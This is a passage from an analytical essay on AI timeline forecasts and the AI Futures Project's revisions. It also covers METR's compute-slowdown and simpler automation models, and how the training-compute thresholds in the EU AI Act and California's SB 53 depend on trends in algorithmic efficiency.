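The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029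 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, as alternatives to the time horizon. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it takes 15 months. With the 5-month doubling time and a current uplift of only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it takes 44 months.

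All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the settings and each method uses the same paths for computing power and staff. One forecaster noted that nobody had updated those paths since December 2025, although their own expectations for AI investment had risen since then.

### A model with fewer parameters

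METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, cuts the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to 8. Kwa objected that a single parameter, the one governing whether horizon doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model drops the time horizon and calculates the growth of software efficiency S as:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

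Here L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all the tasks doubles the labour available for each of the rest. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Kwa fixes the paths of both staff (L) and compute (C) in advance. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by 2032.

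The date depends most on β and on how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. Nobody has measured either trend for long. Kwa also could not test the model against past data, because AI did little AI research before 2025 and the model's main effect was therefore almost absent from that data.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the time horizon if compute growth slowed. METR's original extrapolation fixed the horizon's doubling time at seven months, without mentioning compute. Whitfill and colleagues derived a link between the two:

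1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Efficiency improves when researchers run experiments, and improvements get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of experiment compute.
3. If training and experiment compute grow together, effective compute also grows in proportion to total research compute.
4. The horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always brings the same percentage increase in the horizon.

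The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of 4 times a year gives 2 times a year. If compute growth halved in this sense, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen.

To test step 4, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line. A 1% increase in compute raised the horizon by about 0.45%, and this single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the line flattened somewhat at the top and the test covered only two families.

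They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

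These delays depend on the assumption in step 2 that only compute drives algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, neither human nor AI labour limits research, so AI researchers cannot set off rapid progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues limit their forecast to a world where this holds. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow much faster than that, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it has begun to matter.

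The steady seven-month doubling of the horizon has also ended. In OpenAI's data, research compute and the horizon had both grown about 3.3 times a year. Under the proportional rule, cutting the doubling time to 3.5 months would require compute to grow about 11 times a year. The horizon of the best models did start doubling about that fast, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. The model may still be right that slower compute growth would slow the horizon's growth, but the ratio between the two growth rates has not stayed fixed.

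### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also rely on trends when they use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety and transparency, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places extra duties on those earning over $500 million a year. Both thresholds work only to the extent that training compute predicts capability.

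As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and 2 above 10^26. They expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval: 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

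Those counts also assume fixed trends. Kumar and Manning averaged a forecast that the compute used for AI would grow 3.4-fold a year with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, giving the forecast three times as much weight, and got 4.1-fold. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023. If efficiency has since grown 3-fold a year, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. At 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 2 × 10^24. By either estimate, the law no longer automatically covers all new models as capable as those it was written for, although the total number of models it covers is growing.

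The most capable models can also fall below a compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they don't meet California's definition of a frontier model, though the law may still cover Anthropic because of a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 3% less compute than the European threshold, so whether the model crosses it depends on how much compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning.

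In 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own efficient models, and the size test would exempt universities and small companies. But a company far below both financial limits could still train a model above the compute threshold, since GPT-4 took about twice that much compute and its final training run cost about $40 million. The plan would also let the government block dangerous deployments, which makes it more important that the threshold covers the right models.

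### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to replace each fixed rate with a range, as Epoch AI did in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI let the baseline efficiency gain vary from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year and capped both algorithmic gains and training budgets. The budget cap was also a range, equivalent to $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single run at 2023 world output. The median forecast was 2029, but the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084.

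A range that wide reflects the uncertainty, but it is little use to someone who must decide this year whether to build a power station. It can also be too narrow. Epoch AI's simulation sampled growth in spending and progress in algorithms independently, so it too rarely produced cases where both were slow or both were fast. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, which has been tested on other technologies, gives a range for the price of computing. No one has a comparable formula for AI capability, so ranges for it come partly from polls of the forecasters themselves.

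Forecasters can instead model what drives the trends. *GATE* (2025), an economic model, links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the automation of work, and the resulting growth back to investment. Such a model can show how a slowdown in one part affects the others, which separate trend lines cannot. But it also needs more parameters, many of them guesses, and leaves more room for mistakes. The model behind the AI Futures Project's widely read forecast left out diminishing returns and contained a bug, and correcting its treatment of early automation moved the forecast date by about two years.

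Scenarios in which a trend breaks on a set date are easier to understand. A planner can ask what happens if compute growth halves in 2028, as Whitfill and colleagues did with OpenAI's projections. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030, and gives a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons it might not. The weakness of these scenarios is that someone has to choose which trend breaks and when. Engineers in 1999 could see that chips would soon reach a power limit, but did not know which trend would break. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, and preparing for several costs more than preparing for one.

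*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's retrospective, describes a way to limit that problem. Its author had written a report in which reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The author said so in the introduction, then focused on how to respond to different events, using a flowchart of possible paths. This works when there is time to respond after an event, so it is less suitable for data centres, which take about two years to build.

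Regular revision keeps errors from building up. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, and the European Commission can amend the Act's threshold. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 between annual reviews of a fixed threshold, and by a factor of 9 between reviews two years apart. More frequent changes would make it hard for companies to know which rules will apply when a training run ends, and would give them more occasions to lobby. Forecasts are easier to revise than laws, but the AI Futures Project's dates moved several years later in one revision and about a year and a half earlier in the next. Anyone who rebuilt a long-term plan after each revision would have spent a lot of money changing direction.

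A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would make a regulator's workload much more predictable. But the regulator would need to know the compute of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. If that run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a sufficiently efficient frontier model could fall below it. One company's very large run would also raise the threshold for every other company, even if their models had become no safer.

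Rules about dangerous models can avoid assuming that compute tracks capability by setting thresholds on measured capability instead. This is the most direct remedy, but also the most expensive to apply. For example, METR can keep its time-horizon measure up with the best models only by paying skilled people to spend days on each new task. Results can also be too uncertain to show whether a model or company has crossed a threshold, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress was.

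A capability test also has to wait until the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it. A regulator could therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must report their plans and test their models, and base stricter duties on the test results. Some harmless models would go through expensive tests, and the regulator would still have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.
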